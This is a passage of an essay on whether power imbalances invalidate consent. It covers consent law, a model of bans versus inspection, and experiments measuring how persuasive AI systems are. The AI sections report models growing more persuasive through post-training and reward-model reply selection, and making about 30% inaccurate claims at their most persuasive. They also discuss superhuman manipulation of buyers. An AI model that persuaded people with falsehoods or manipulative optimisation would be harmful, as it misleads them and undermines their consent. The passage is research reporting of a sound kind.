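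In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, a body of EU regulators, applied this idea to employers. It considers employees unlikely to consent freely, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. But if a film crew wants to film part of an office, the people who work there can validly agree to appear in the background, provided that anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere and suffers no penalty. The employer is no less powerful in this case, but employees can refuse without being penalized, so the power gap alone does not invalidate their consent.

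### "No defence" and "impossible"

Under the Canadian provision, consent is no defence, so a 15-year-old's agreement does not protect the adult, but she may still have validly agreed. The provision therefore does not imply that someone under the age of consent "cannot consent", as people often say. Rees and Ichikawa (2024), in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, point out that even official documents blur this distinction, including a web page from Canada's Department of Justice. The Canadian government history also blurs it by describing girls under 12 as "legally unable to consent".

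Canadian lawmakers had a basis for distinguishing a lack of consent from consent that the law disregards. At a committee hearing on Bill C-22, an earlier, unsuccessful bill to raise the age of consent to 16, a witness explained that a 15-year-old can sexually assault another 15-year-old, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Sexual activity without consent is assault whatever the ages involved, so the age rule adds a prohibition that applies even when there is consent.

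The American statute gives stronger evidence. In the 2022 Act that extended the custody rule, Congress also made it a crime to engage in a sexual act without the other person's consent, with a maximum sentence of life. The maximum for the custody offences is 15 years. If a prisoner could never consent to sex with a guard, every case under the custody rule would also be a case of the far more serious crime. Part of the lesser offence's purpose may well be to spare prosecutors from having to prove that consent was absent, but that purpose does not require consent to be impossible.

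Of the four rules, only the European one treats the imbalance as a reason to think the consent itself is invalid, and it does so case by case. The others restrict what the stronger party may do and leave open whether the weaker party has consented.

### How a consensual relationship can still be wrong

Rees and Ichikawa argue that the law is right to leave this open. In one of their two main cases, Lily, who is 15, has a relationship with Kyle, who is 22. She is enthusiastic, often takes the initiative, and is proud that an adult is interested in her. In the other, Gregory, a professor in his mid-40s, cultivates the infatuation of Taylor, a 20-year-old student, until she kisses him and they begin an affair. Rees and Ichikawa think that both men seriously wrong their partners, but that both relationships are consensual. They use "consent" to mean valid consent, which requires more than saying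 yes.

Their first argument concerns competence. Many people accept that a teenager like Lily can decide whether to have sex with a boyfriend her own age, so she is not incompetent about sex in general. Rees and Ichikawa suspect that anyone who calls her incompetent only to decide about partners at least four years older is choosing that category to fit the verdict. That would be circular, because her incompetence was supposed to explain why the relationship is wrong. They accept that most or all young children understand too little about sex to consent to it.

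They also argue that if Lily's agreement counted for nothing, what Kyle did would be morally equivalent to having sex with her after she had refused, which seems clearly mistaken. Like defenders of partial validity, they think a defective yes differs from a no, but they explain the difference by saying that her consent is real and that what Kyle did was wrong for another reason.

Their last argument is about the harm of denying that Taylor consented. They use the term "agential demotion" for treating a person who can consent as though she could not. Suppose Taylor realizes years later that Gregory wronged her. If every wrong of this kind requires a lack of consent, she has to conclude either that he did not wrong her or that she was incapable of making her own decision. The second conclusion could lead her to distrust her judgement more widely, let other people decide for her, and avoid relationships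 that would be good for her.

This is a good reason not to tell Taylor that she was incompetent. It is a weaker reason to think her consent was valid, because someone else's influence can invalidate even a competent person's consent. Rees and Ichikawa reply that Lily and Taylor do not feel pressured and are better placed than outsiders to know whether they consented. They accept that people often struggle to know whether they are being mistreated, since grooming works partly by hiding the abuse. But people seem to have the same difficulty knowing whether their consent is valid. Taylor knows she wanted the affair, but she may not know how much of that desire Gregory produced on purpose, and a far more skilful persuader's influence could be even harder to detect.

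Rees and Ichikawa do not fully explain where the wrong comes from, but they suggest several sources. Adults have special duties of care towards children, as teachers do towards students, and intimacy creates further duties. They also think it is plausibly wrong to engineer a situation that you have excellent reason to believe someone will correctly regret. As evidence that regret is common, they cite a 1986 survey in which graduate students who reported sexual contact with their educators judged it more negatively in retrospect.

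The point about regret applies to predictive asymmetry. Ruth's neighbour can't tell whether she will regret buying his car, but a system that foresees nearly all her reactions may know that she will have good reason to regret it, and that she will. On this account, the system could wrong her by selling her the car even if her consent were valid. Better prediction would then give the stronger party more duties without reducing the weaker party's power to consent.

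### What a teacher owes a student

Srinivasan's *Sex as a Pedagogical Failure* cites a 2014 survey which found that 84% of American universities had policies on relationships between staff and students, up from an estimated 17% in 1989. Of the universities with restrictions, 98% justified them by the difference in power.

Universities borrowed this reasoning from employment law. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a bank teller whose supervisor had repeatedly coerced her into sex over four years. It held that the question was whether she had welcomed his advances, not whether she had taken part voluntarily, because an employee may agree for fear of losing her job. Srinivasan thinks some students agree to sex with professors out of a similar fear. But others pursue a professor because they find him attractive, and are not afraid of him. To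 cover those cases, a university would have to say that adult students cannot consent to sex with professors. Feminist critics in the 1980s compared this to the rapist's logic that "no means yes", since it implies that a woman's yes means no.

Srinivasan thinks that a professor who sleeps with an infatuated student fails her as a teacher, even if she fully consents. A teacher knows things that a student wants to know, and implicitly promises to help her learn them. The student's desire to be like him may turn into desire for him. Sigmund Freud saw a similar process in psychoanalysis, where patients fall in love with their analysts. He insisted that the analyst must use the patient's feelings for her treatment and never for his own satisfaction, and Srinivasan holds teachers to the same standard.

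This wrong depends on what the stronger party has promised to do with his advantage. A system that presents itself as Ruth's adviser has arguably promised to make her as knowledgeable as it is, which a used-car salesman has not, so if it used her trust to sell her something, it would fail her as an adviser even if the sale were consensual.

### Whether an imbalance of power can rule consent out

In a 1988 article that Rees and Ichikawa quote, the legal scholar Phyllis Coleman draws on Freud to argue that an infatuated student has never agreed to sex with the actual professor. On her account, the student wants an idealized person she has created in her mind, and she does not know this because her motives are unconscious. But people also idealize partners of equal power, so the argument would invalidate the consent of many happy couples.

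Rees and Ichikawa suggest that people who say students cannot consent to sex with professors do not quite believe it. Almost everyone agrees that sex without consent is rape, yet few supporters of university bans call for professors like Gregory to be prosecuted for rape.

In *Consent to Sex in a Non-Ideal World* (Kukla and Greasley, 2026), the philosopher Quill Kukla argues against the broader claim that inequality always prevents consent. Kukla says that nobody is ever free of unequal power, because one partner will be richer, be more outgoing or have more friends. If consent required full autonomy, no sex or medical treatment would be consensual. Kukla therefore treats autonomy as a continuum and thinks that partial autonomy can be enough, depending on the circumstances. Anderson (2022), in *A Phenomenological Approach to Sexual Consent*, interprets Kukla as arguing in an earlier paper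 that consent itself comes in degrees.

One of Kukla's main examples is moderate dementia. The abilities that consent requires decline unevenly, with no single moment at which the person loses them, and they vary with tiredness, stress and company. Kukla would support the person's agency, which Kukla calls scaffolding, instead of forbidding her to have sex. A partner could learn to recognize signs of hesitation, for example, and a nursing home could provide privacy and someone to talk to. Two people with the same cognitive abilities may therefore differ in whether they can consent if only one of them can easily leave or ask for help.

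But in the University of Oxford transcript, Kukla also says some imbalances are so great that consent is "literally impossible", such as those between an adult and a small child, or between a disabled person and a carer she depends on completely. This comes close to the gap threshold view. However, the standard conditions for consent seem to explain both examples. The child does not understand what she is agreeing to, and the disabled person may be unable to refuse safely. Neither example shows whether consent would be valid if a competent adult who could refuse without penalty dealt with someone vastly more persuasive.

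### When a ban works better than inspection

A ban can be justified even if many of the agreements it covers are valid. Suppose 1,000 people each make an agreement with a stronger party, and 100 of the agreements are invalid. An inspector who examines them all misses 20% of the invalid agreements and wrongly rejects 10% of the valid ones.

| Policy | Invalid agreements that go ahead | Valid agreements lost |
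|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 100 | 0 |
| Inspect, missing 20% | 20 | 90 |
| Inspect, missing 90% | 90 | 90 |
| Ban everything | 0 | 900 |

Compared with the first kind of inspection, a ban stops 20 more invalid agreements but also prevents 810 more valid ones. The ban is better only if one invalid agreement does more than 810/20 = 40.5 times as much harm as the loss of one valid agreement. If the stronger party becomes so skilled that the inspector misses 90% of the invalid agreements, the ban stops 90 that she would have let through, and this threshold falls to 810/90 = 9.

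In general, if the inspector misses a proportion *m* of the invalid agreements, a ban is better than inspection when an invalid agreement is more than 8.1/*m* times as bad as a lost valid one. Suppose it is 16.2 times as bad, and *m* equals the capability gap *g*. Then lawmakers should inspect sales by Ruth's neighbour (*g* = 0.1) and the experienced salesman (0.4), but ban sales by the AI agent (0.6) and the system that foresees nearly all her reactions (0.95). The switch comes at 0.5, although nothing about Ruth's consent changes abruptly there and the inspector's work only becomes gradually less reliable. A sharp rule is therefore not evidence that validity collapses where the rule takes effect.

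An inspector who rejects 10% of the invalid agreements and 10% of the valid ones does no better than someone who rejects every tenth agreement at random. Inspection is then never better than both banning all the agreements and allowing them all. Lawmakers should ban them all if an invalid agreement does more than nine times as much harm as the loss of a valid one, and allow them all if it does less.

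In the example, the stronger party's skill only makes invalid agreements harder to detect, but it would probably also make them more common. If half of the 1,000 agreements were invalid and the inspector still missed 90% of them, 450 invalid agreements would go ahead and she would wrongly reject 50 valid ones. A ban would stop those 450 but lose another 450 valid agreements, so it would be better whenever an invalid agreement did more harm than the loss of a valid one.

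The harm done by blocking valid agreements also helps explain why the law treats guards and surgeons differently. A surgeon knows far more than her patient, who may be frightened and in pain, but a ban on operations would kill people. A ban on sex between guards and prisoners does much less harm, and an inspector would find it very hard to tell which prisoners were afraid to refuse. Rees and Ichikawa similarly argue that rules about age or professors are fairly simple to apply and do little collateral damage, whereas a ban on manipulative "pick-up artists" in bars would be hard to write without catching many innocent people.

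### Lines drawn for AI

The law professor Jennifer Bard (2023) makes the most direct proposal to apply this reasoning to AI in *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*. She calls for a ban on using persuasive AI to obtain consent for biomedical research until people know more about how to reduce the threat. American review boards must already approve the advertisements and consent materials that potential participants see, but they can't read in advance a conversation that an AI system will invent for each person. The system might appear as a famous scientist to one volunteer and as a film star to another, or copy a volunteer's own manner and voice. Bard notes that researchers could not do any of this in person.

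In the example's terms, adaptive persuasion raises the board's miss rate. Bard also argues that invalid consent is especially harmful here, because researchers run studies to gain knowledge rather than to serve participants' interests, and companies under pressure to fill their trials stand to make large profits if a drug is approved. However, a board could also test the system on hundreds of simulated volunteers, fix its voice and appearance, and review recordings afterwards. Whether a ban is better depends on how much manipulation those checks would miss, which Bard does not estimate.

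The proposal also depends on a fact that is harder to establish than those the older rules mostly rely on. A court can establish someone's age from a birth certificate and a prisoner's custody from prison records, but it has no such record of whether an AI system is persuasive. Bard acknowledges that it has always been hard to separate selling a study from informing people about its benefits. If regulators had to examine each conversation to decide whether the ban applied, the ban would not remove the need for case-by-case inspection.

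The European Union has already legislated. Bard was writing about a proposal that covered subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups. The ban that the EU adopted in Article 5 of its AI Act, and has applied since February 2025, is broader. It covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if four further conditions hold:

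- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate prohibition covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either prohibition face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

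Like the Canadian rule, the ban on manipulation has no general exception for people who agreed to the influence. But it sets no threshold for the gap in ability between the parties, because it depends on which techniques a system uses and what they do to people. A crude system may break the law if it deceives a car buyer into serious harm, even if a system with vast persuasive ability would comply by explaining the car plainly. Under the accompanying recitals, ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

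If the AI sales agent hid the problem with the wheelchair from Ruth, a regulator would need evidence of a manipulative or deceptive technique, of its effect on her decision, and of significant harm, which can include financial harm. It would not be enough for Ruth to show that the agent was very good at selling. The more skilful the agent, the harder the required evidence would be to find. A bright-line rule would have to use something outsiders could check more easily, such as whether the seller's system changes its pitch in response to a customer's face and voice.

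## Experiments on how persuasive AI systems have become

The claim that consent becomes invalid at a certain capability gap would be easier to defend if people's resistance dropped suddenly once a persuader reached a certain level of skill. Researchers have tested AI systems of very different abilities on well over 100,000 participants, so we can check whether persuasive power has so far risen smoothly or jumped.

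Most of these experiments concern political opinions. A participant rates how strongly she agrees with a policy, usually from 0 to 100, then reads an argument or chats with an AI that tries to persuade her, and rates her agreement again. The researchers compare her group's average with that of a control group that got no such argument. An effect of 10 points means her group's average ended up 10 points closer to the AI's side than the control group's.

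### Persuasion and model size

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write short messages about ten American policy issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 people. A model of average size shifted readers by 5.8 points. Each doubling of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, added about 0.9 points, so going from 1 billion parameters to 2 billion added as much persuasive effect as going from 100 billion to 200 billion. Curves that let the gain per doubling grow or shrink with model size fitted the data no better than a constant gain.

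The researchers scored each model out of 3 for writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less seemed to persuade nobody, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers controlled for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. This threshold is real, but it marks the point where a model can write a relevant argument at all, far below the level of ability at which anyone would worry about consent.

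The largest models already had perfect scores, so Hackenburg and colleagues expected written messages to gain little from further growth in model size. But that limit on written messages doesn't show how persuasive the same models can be in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied conversations between 19 models and 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

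In these conversations, a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points. A flexible curve again predicted the results no better than a straight line. At that rate, doubling the 9.4-point effect of the study's average condition would take almost a million times as much computation. These results show no sign that increasing size alone will soon produce a jump in persuasiveness.

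### Gains that do not come from size

Developers can make a model more persuasive without making it bigger. The 2025 study included two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, that the researchers believed to be the same size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than the study's straight-line trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. The difference came from post-training, the further training developers do after a model has learned from a huge amount of text. Persuasiveness can therefore rise smoothly with size and still jump between releases.

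Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model, using 56,283 conversations, to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two openly available models, but only about 0.6 points to that of the leading commercial models. The smaller open model rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The most capable of Ruth's sellers would use a less crude version of this method, predicting her reaction to each possible sentence before choosing one.

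The researchers gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons behind it, and in some cases details such as age, education and politics. This increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. A seller with years of Ruth's messages and purchases would know far more about her, so a more detailed profile could still help. But the result suggests that these models' persuasive advantage came mostly from arguments that work on many people.

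The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. But the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time otherwise. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims they made were inaccurate.

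The falsehoods may have been a by-product of saying so much. When the researchers told one model to make up its evidence, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. If that holds generally, a seller who had to tell Ruth only the truth would still be almost as persuasive. This fits the theoretical result that a speaker can steer a listener by carefully choosing which true statements to make.

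Using facts does not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Telling the models to use facts made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Across all seven models, the instruction made no overall difference.

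Chen and colleagues also compared AI with campaign advertising. Conversations with AI raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, and a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. An earlier experiment with an older model found no significant difference between the two. The researchers conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. They may be right, but two experiments with different participants are not enough to establish whether persuasiveness improved gradually or suddenly.

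### AI against expert persuaders

In early comparisons, AI was roughly as persuasive as people. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis that pooled seven studies and also found that AI was about as persuasive as people on average.

Newer models have overtaken human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In each conversation in the first three experiments, a British participant discussed one of ten policies by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether the other party was a person or an AI. The AI models followed an instruction to provide facts, and the human persuaders' conditions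 became more favourable with each experiment.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Came top among 1,154 people in a four-round contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | Spent about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
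| 19 professional canvassers | Typically had about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place.

Coaching helped less than the table might suggest. AI's lead of 4.1 points compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment. On the same basis, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points, not 4.6, so the gap shrank. But the debaters' effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. None of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments did better than AI. The best had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

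In these results, coached champions were 5.0 points more persuasive than ordinary people, and AI was another 4.1 points ahead of the champions. If we measured Ruth's sellers this way, the AI sales agent would be about as far above an excellent salesman as he is above her neighbour. There is no sign in these figures that people's resistance collapses once AI becomes more persuasive than the best human.

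A modest shift in average opinion can change many people's answers. Among participants who opposed a policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. Suppose, for example, that 100 opponents have ratings spread evenly from 30 to 49, and anyone at 50 or above says yes. Raising every rating by 8 points would win over 40 people, and raising every rating by 13 would win over 65. If all 100 had started at 40, a 9-point increase would have won over nobody and a 10-point increase would have won over everybody. The number of people who assent can therefore jump even when the persuader's influence on each of them grows smoothly.

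Prior knowledge gave people only slight protection against AI's extra persuasiveness. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. This counts against the hope that a well-informed buyer will respond to a very capable seller much as she would to an ordinary one. But the comparison measured people's knowledge, not their competence to decide.

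### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made its replies about as short and slow as a person's. It normally sent replies of 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, some participants talked to an AI whose replies averaged 55 words and took about 92 seconds to arrive. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between this AI and the coached debaters was zero, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way.

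Hackenburg and colleagues think AI was more persuasive than humans because it could make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and humans did not differ significantly. Restricting the AI also lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, by more than it lowered their ratings of how well it understood them.

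This explanation is plausible but not certain. The restriction changed both speed and length, so we can't tell which mattered more, and there were only 13 groups. More claims might persuade by adding evidence, by making a listener more likely to hear the one argument that appeals to her, or by making the case look strong. The difference matters for consent because Ruth would be using her own judgement if the thirtieth fact about a car happened to be the one she cared about, but hardly using it if she gave in because of the number of facts.

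Each additional claim was also associated with a smaller gain in persuasion. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, went with a gain of 4.2 points. If the pattern continued, another gain of that size would take about 114 claims in total, which few people could absorb in 15 minutes. Human attention should therefore limit how much an AI can persuade people by making more claims.

Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. This is a problem for consent's information condition, because people felt better informed whether or not the information was true.

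Regulators could easily check whether a sales system obeyed a legal limit on the length and speed of its messages. The experiment suggests that such a limit would have made the models it tested only as persuasive as the best human persuaders. Nobody has shown that the limit would have the same effect on much more capable models.

### From opinions to signatures and gifts

Experiments in which people sign something or hand over money come closer to measuring consent than experiments that report an average shift in opinion. If Ruth's rating of a car rises from 40 to 53, she may like it more without having agreed to anything.

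In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after a conversation of about seven minutes. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a non-political chat.

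The conditions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

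The same study also has a more reassuring finding. AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but it produced extra signatures mainly among people who already had. Many of those who signed may therefore have been acting on a view they held before the conversation, so the AI's influence does not necessarily make their signatures meaningless.

In the last of the four experiments with expert persuaders, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text conversation. Their partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

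Most of AI's advantage came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers. The experiment does not show whether the additional donors' consent was valid. The researchers had told the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Someone who gave because she learned this may have given more valid consent than someone who gave without knowing it, but a donor who felt that the AI had led her from small commitments to a larger one may have a complaint.

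A convincing adviser does not always change what people do. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, also let people discuss a donation with an AI or a human adviser, or decide without advice. Participants judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. This result may differ from that of the Save the Children experiment because an adviser need not be trying to raise money. If so, a system's goal may matter as much as how persuasive it could be.

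### After the conversation and outside the experiment

The effects on people's opinions mostly faded over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Among people in the donation experiment who received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation did not detectably increase the share they gave. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance.

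Fading influence would not help Ruth much if she had already paid. A right to cancel might help, but a two-week limit would perhaps be too short, since 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in the 2025 study. A fading effect also doesn't prove that the original opinion was poorly founded, because people forget good reasons too.

The experiments also leave out much of ordinary persuasion. In the expert study, paid volunteers exchanged text messages with strangers and could give away at most £1. People might resist more if £9,000 were at stake, and a friend or a face-to-face salesman might do better than the canvassers did by text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that most earlier experiments concerned public policy, used British or American participants, and did not record how often models resorted to manipulation. Their results therefore don't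 distinguish a ten-point shift produced by good reasons from one produced by pressure.

Hiding the persuader's identity may also have affected the results. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening with an AI, which some believed was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They seem to have thought there was little point in arguing with something they could not persuade. Telling Ruth that her seller is an AI might therefore fail as a safeguard by making her less resistant.

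Tadepalli argues that the advantage AI shows in experiments has not appeared outside them. Campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to these models, yet he finds no evidence of large-scale persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly expects persuasive ability to be harder to turn into real influence. A likely reason is that few people will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot unless someone pays them. This obstacle is much smaller when a system is asking for consent. Ruth, for example, has come to the seller because she wants a car, so the seller doesn't have to find listeners as a campaign does.

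### How far persuasion could go

No experiment has tested a persuader far beyond the models available in early 2026. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) ranks persuasive ability in tiers, from the median person through the median professional and the best humans to superhuman. Linch's definition of persuasion is broad and includes building relationships and inventing ideologies as well as winning arguments. Contributors to AI safety forums disagree about whether an AI could reach the top tier, and the experiments are relevant to several of their arguments.

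Some sceptics argue that the communication channel limits how persuasive an AI can be. A superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces, and a superhuman persuader might likewise fail if it could send only a few hundred words. The restricted AI's results partly support this, since it lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters. But a more capable system might make better use of 55 words than Claude or GPT did. It might also be able to use a voice, images and months of conversation.

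Text also limits how well a system can predict Ruth's behavior. To control exactly what she did, the system would need to know a great deal about the state of her brain, and text conveys little of that. Small errors might also grow quickly, as they do in weather forecasts. This is a good objection to the idea that a few well-chosen words could make anyone do anything. It matters less for consent, because a seller only needs Ruth to say yes once, when she is already considering it.

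Another argument for a low ceiling on persuasion is that the ability to persuade others has long affected how many children people had, so evolution may have made humans very good at it. There was no similar pressure to be good at advanced mathematics, so AI has more room to surpass us there. AI's victory over champion debaters depended on speed and volume, so it is compatible with humans already being close to the limit of what a given number of words can do.

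People who believe in superhuman persuasion reply that no single human technique works on everyone, but most people can be persuaded by someone. Suppose five persuaders with different styles each have an independent 15% chance of winning Ruth over. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. An AI that could imitate all five and work out which would succeed could therefore persuade her 56% of the time without being better than a human at any one style. So far, studies have found little benefit from this strategy. Personal details added only 0.4 points in the 2025 study, and the mixture of techniques in the petition study beat the best single technique by only 2.5 percentage points. Later models may be better at judging which approach suits each person.

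People also disagree about whether training will make AI more persuasive gradually or suddenly. An AI can practise mathematics by checking millions of answers automatically, but practising persuasion requires real people, who are slow and expensive, so progress could stay gradual. However, a large company could collect far more conversations from its customers than the 56,283 that researchers used to predict people's reactions. If it trained its sales agent on which replies led to purchases, the agent's persuasive power could rise sharply from one version to the next, and customers like Ruth would be talking to the new version before any outside researcher had tested it.

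## Experiments on how people give and judge consent

In the AI persuasion experiments, people signed petitions or gave money after a skilled persuader had spent several minutes trying to convince them. People also agree to much more intrusive requests from someone who hardly tries to persuade them.

### Handing over a phone

In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns invited 203 students to a university laboratory. The experimenter, another undergraduate in ordinary clothes, asked 103 of them to unlock their phones and hand them over. The experimenter said only that they needed to take the phone out of the room for a moment to "check for some things". The other 100 sat in the same room with the same experimenter and just imagined the request. Only 28% of this group predicted that they would agree, and 14% thought a reasonable person would. Of the 103 students who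 were asked, 100 handed over their phones, even though half of the students in the study kept passwords or other sensitive information on theirs.

Sommers and Bohns wanted to know how well judges can assess consent to police searches. American police may search someone without a warrant if she agrees voluntarily, and if the officers were polite, judges usually infer that she felt free to refuse. In six months of 2006, police in Los Angeles asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and three refused. Sommers and Bohns offered people a $1 bonus for guessing what percentage of the drivers had agreed, and the average guess was 65%.

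In a second laboratory experiment, the experimenter told some students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their payment. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) later found the same gap between prediction and behaviour for bag searches, and in a more representative sample.

| Request | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
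|---|---|---|
| Phone, first experiment | 28% | 97% |
| Phone, second experiment, no notice of the right to refuse | 12% | 90% |
| Phone, second experiment, with notice | 30% | 83% |
| Digital device, 2024 paper | 27% | 92% |
| Car search by Los Angeles police | 65% | 99.98% |

Refusal was therefore rare even when the person asking had no special skill at persuasion. If consent became void whenever refusal was rare, the gap threshold would be close to 0, and many agreements between students would be void. A defender of the gap threshold needs some other sign that consent has failed. Agreement rates are also a poor measure of persuasive power for requests like this one, because if 97% of people agree when a student asks, even a superhuman persuader could add only three percentage points.

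The experimenter had advantages other than skill. She was running the study, and the students probably trusted the university not to harm them. In the second experiment, 60% of those who received no notice were unsure whether they could refuse and still take part and be paid. Ruth's position with the £9,000 car is different, because people walk away from salesmen all the time.

Sommers and Bohns suggest that people agree partly because refusing is embarrassing, as a refusal implies that the person asking is untrustworthy or that the request is improper. In earlier studies by Bohns and colleagues, participants asked more than 14,000 strangers for favours such as telling a lie or vandalizing a library book. Strangers found it harder to refuse in person than people expected, and fewer agreed when the request came by flyer or email. An AI seller that only sends text may therefore put less of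 this pressure on Ruth than a student standing beside her would. A system with a human face and voice might restore some of that pressure.

A high rate of agreement does not prove that the students' consent was invalid, because some may not have minded lending their phones. But students who were actually asked rated their freedom to refuse at 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, while those who only imagined the request expected a rating of 4.1. The clearest examples of people acting against their own judgement are the 17 students in the second experiment who handed over their phones and then said that a reasonable person would not have done so.

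Telling students about their right to refuse changed their beliefs more than their behavior. With the notice, 81% knew that they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30% without it. Agreement fell only from 90% (47 of 52) to 83% (44 of 53), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons and not because they lack information, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of the notice.

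These wrong predictions matter for anyone who has to check consent afterwards. A regulator who reads the transcript of Ruth's conversation and asks herself whether she would have felt free to refuse is in the same position as the students who only imagined the request. She will probably overestimate how free Ruth felt, and the Los Angeles guesses suggest that rewarding her for accuracy would not correct this.

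### What ordinary people count as consent

In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers found that most Americans do not think a lie about something decisive invalidates consent. Most philosophers think it does, and that is also the usual legal rule. In one of her stories, Ellen, who refuses to sleep with married men, sleeps with Frank after he falsely tells her that he is single. A hundred people rated whether Ellen had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Their average answer was 77, although they also rated Frank's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness.

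Sommers found the same pattern for surgery, police searches, medical research and the sale of a house, and again in a nationally representative sample. The table gives average ratings from several of her experiments, with standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers varied.

| Story | Average consent rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Man lies about being single | 77 | 27 |
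| Seller lies about termites in a house | 73 | 31 |
| Surgeon lies that insurance will pay for an ankle operation | 67 | 40 |
| Man lies about having HIV and infects his partner | 49 | 42 |
| Man threatens to reveal a woman's secret unless she sleeps with him | 31 | 31 |
| Man impersonates his twin brother to sleep with the brother's girlfriend | 26 | 39 |
| Surgeon operates on a bunion after the patient refuses | 8 | 22 |

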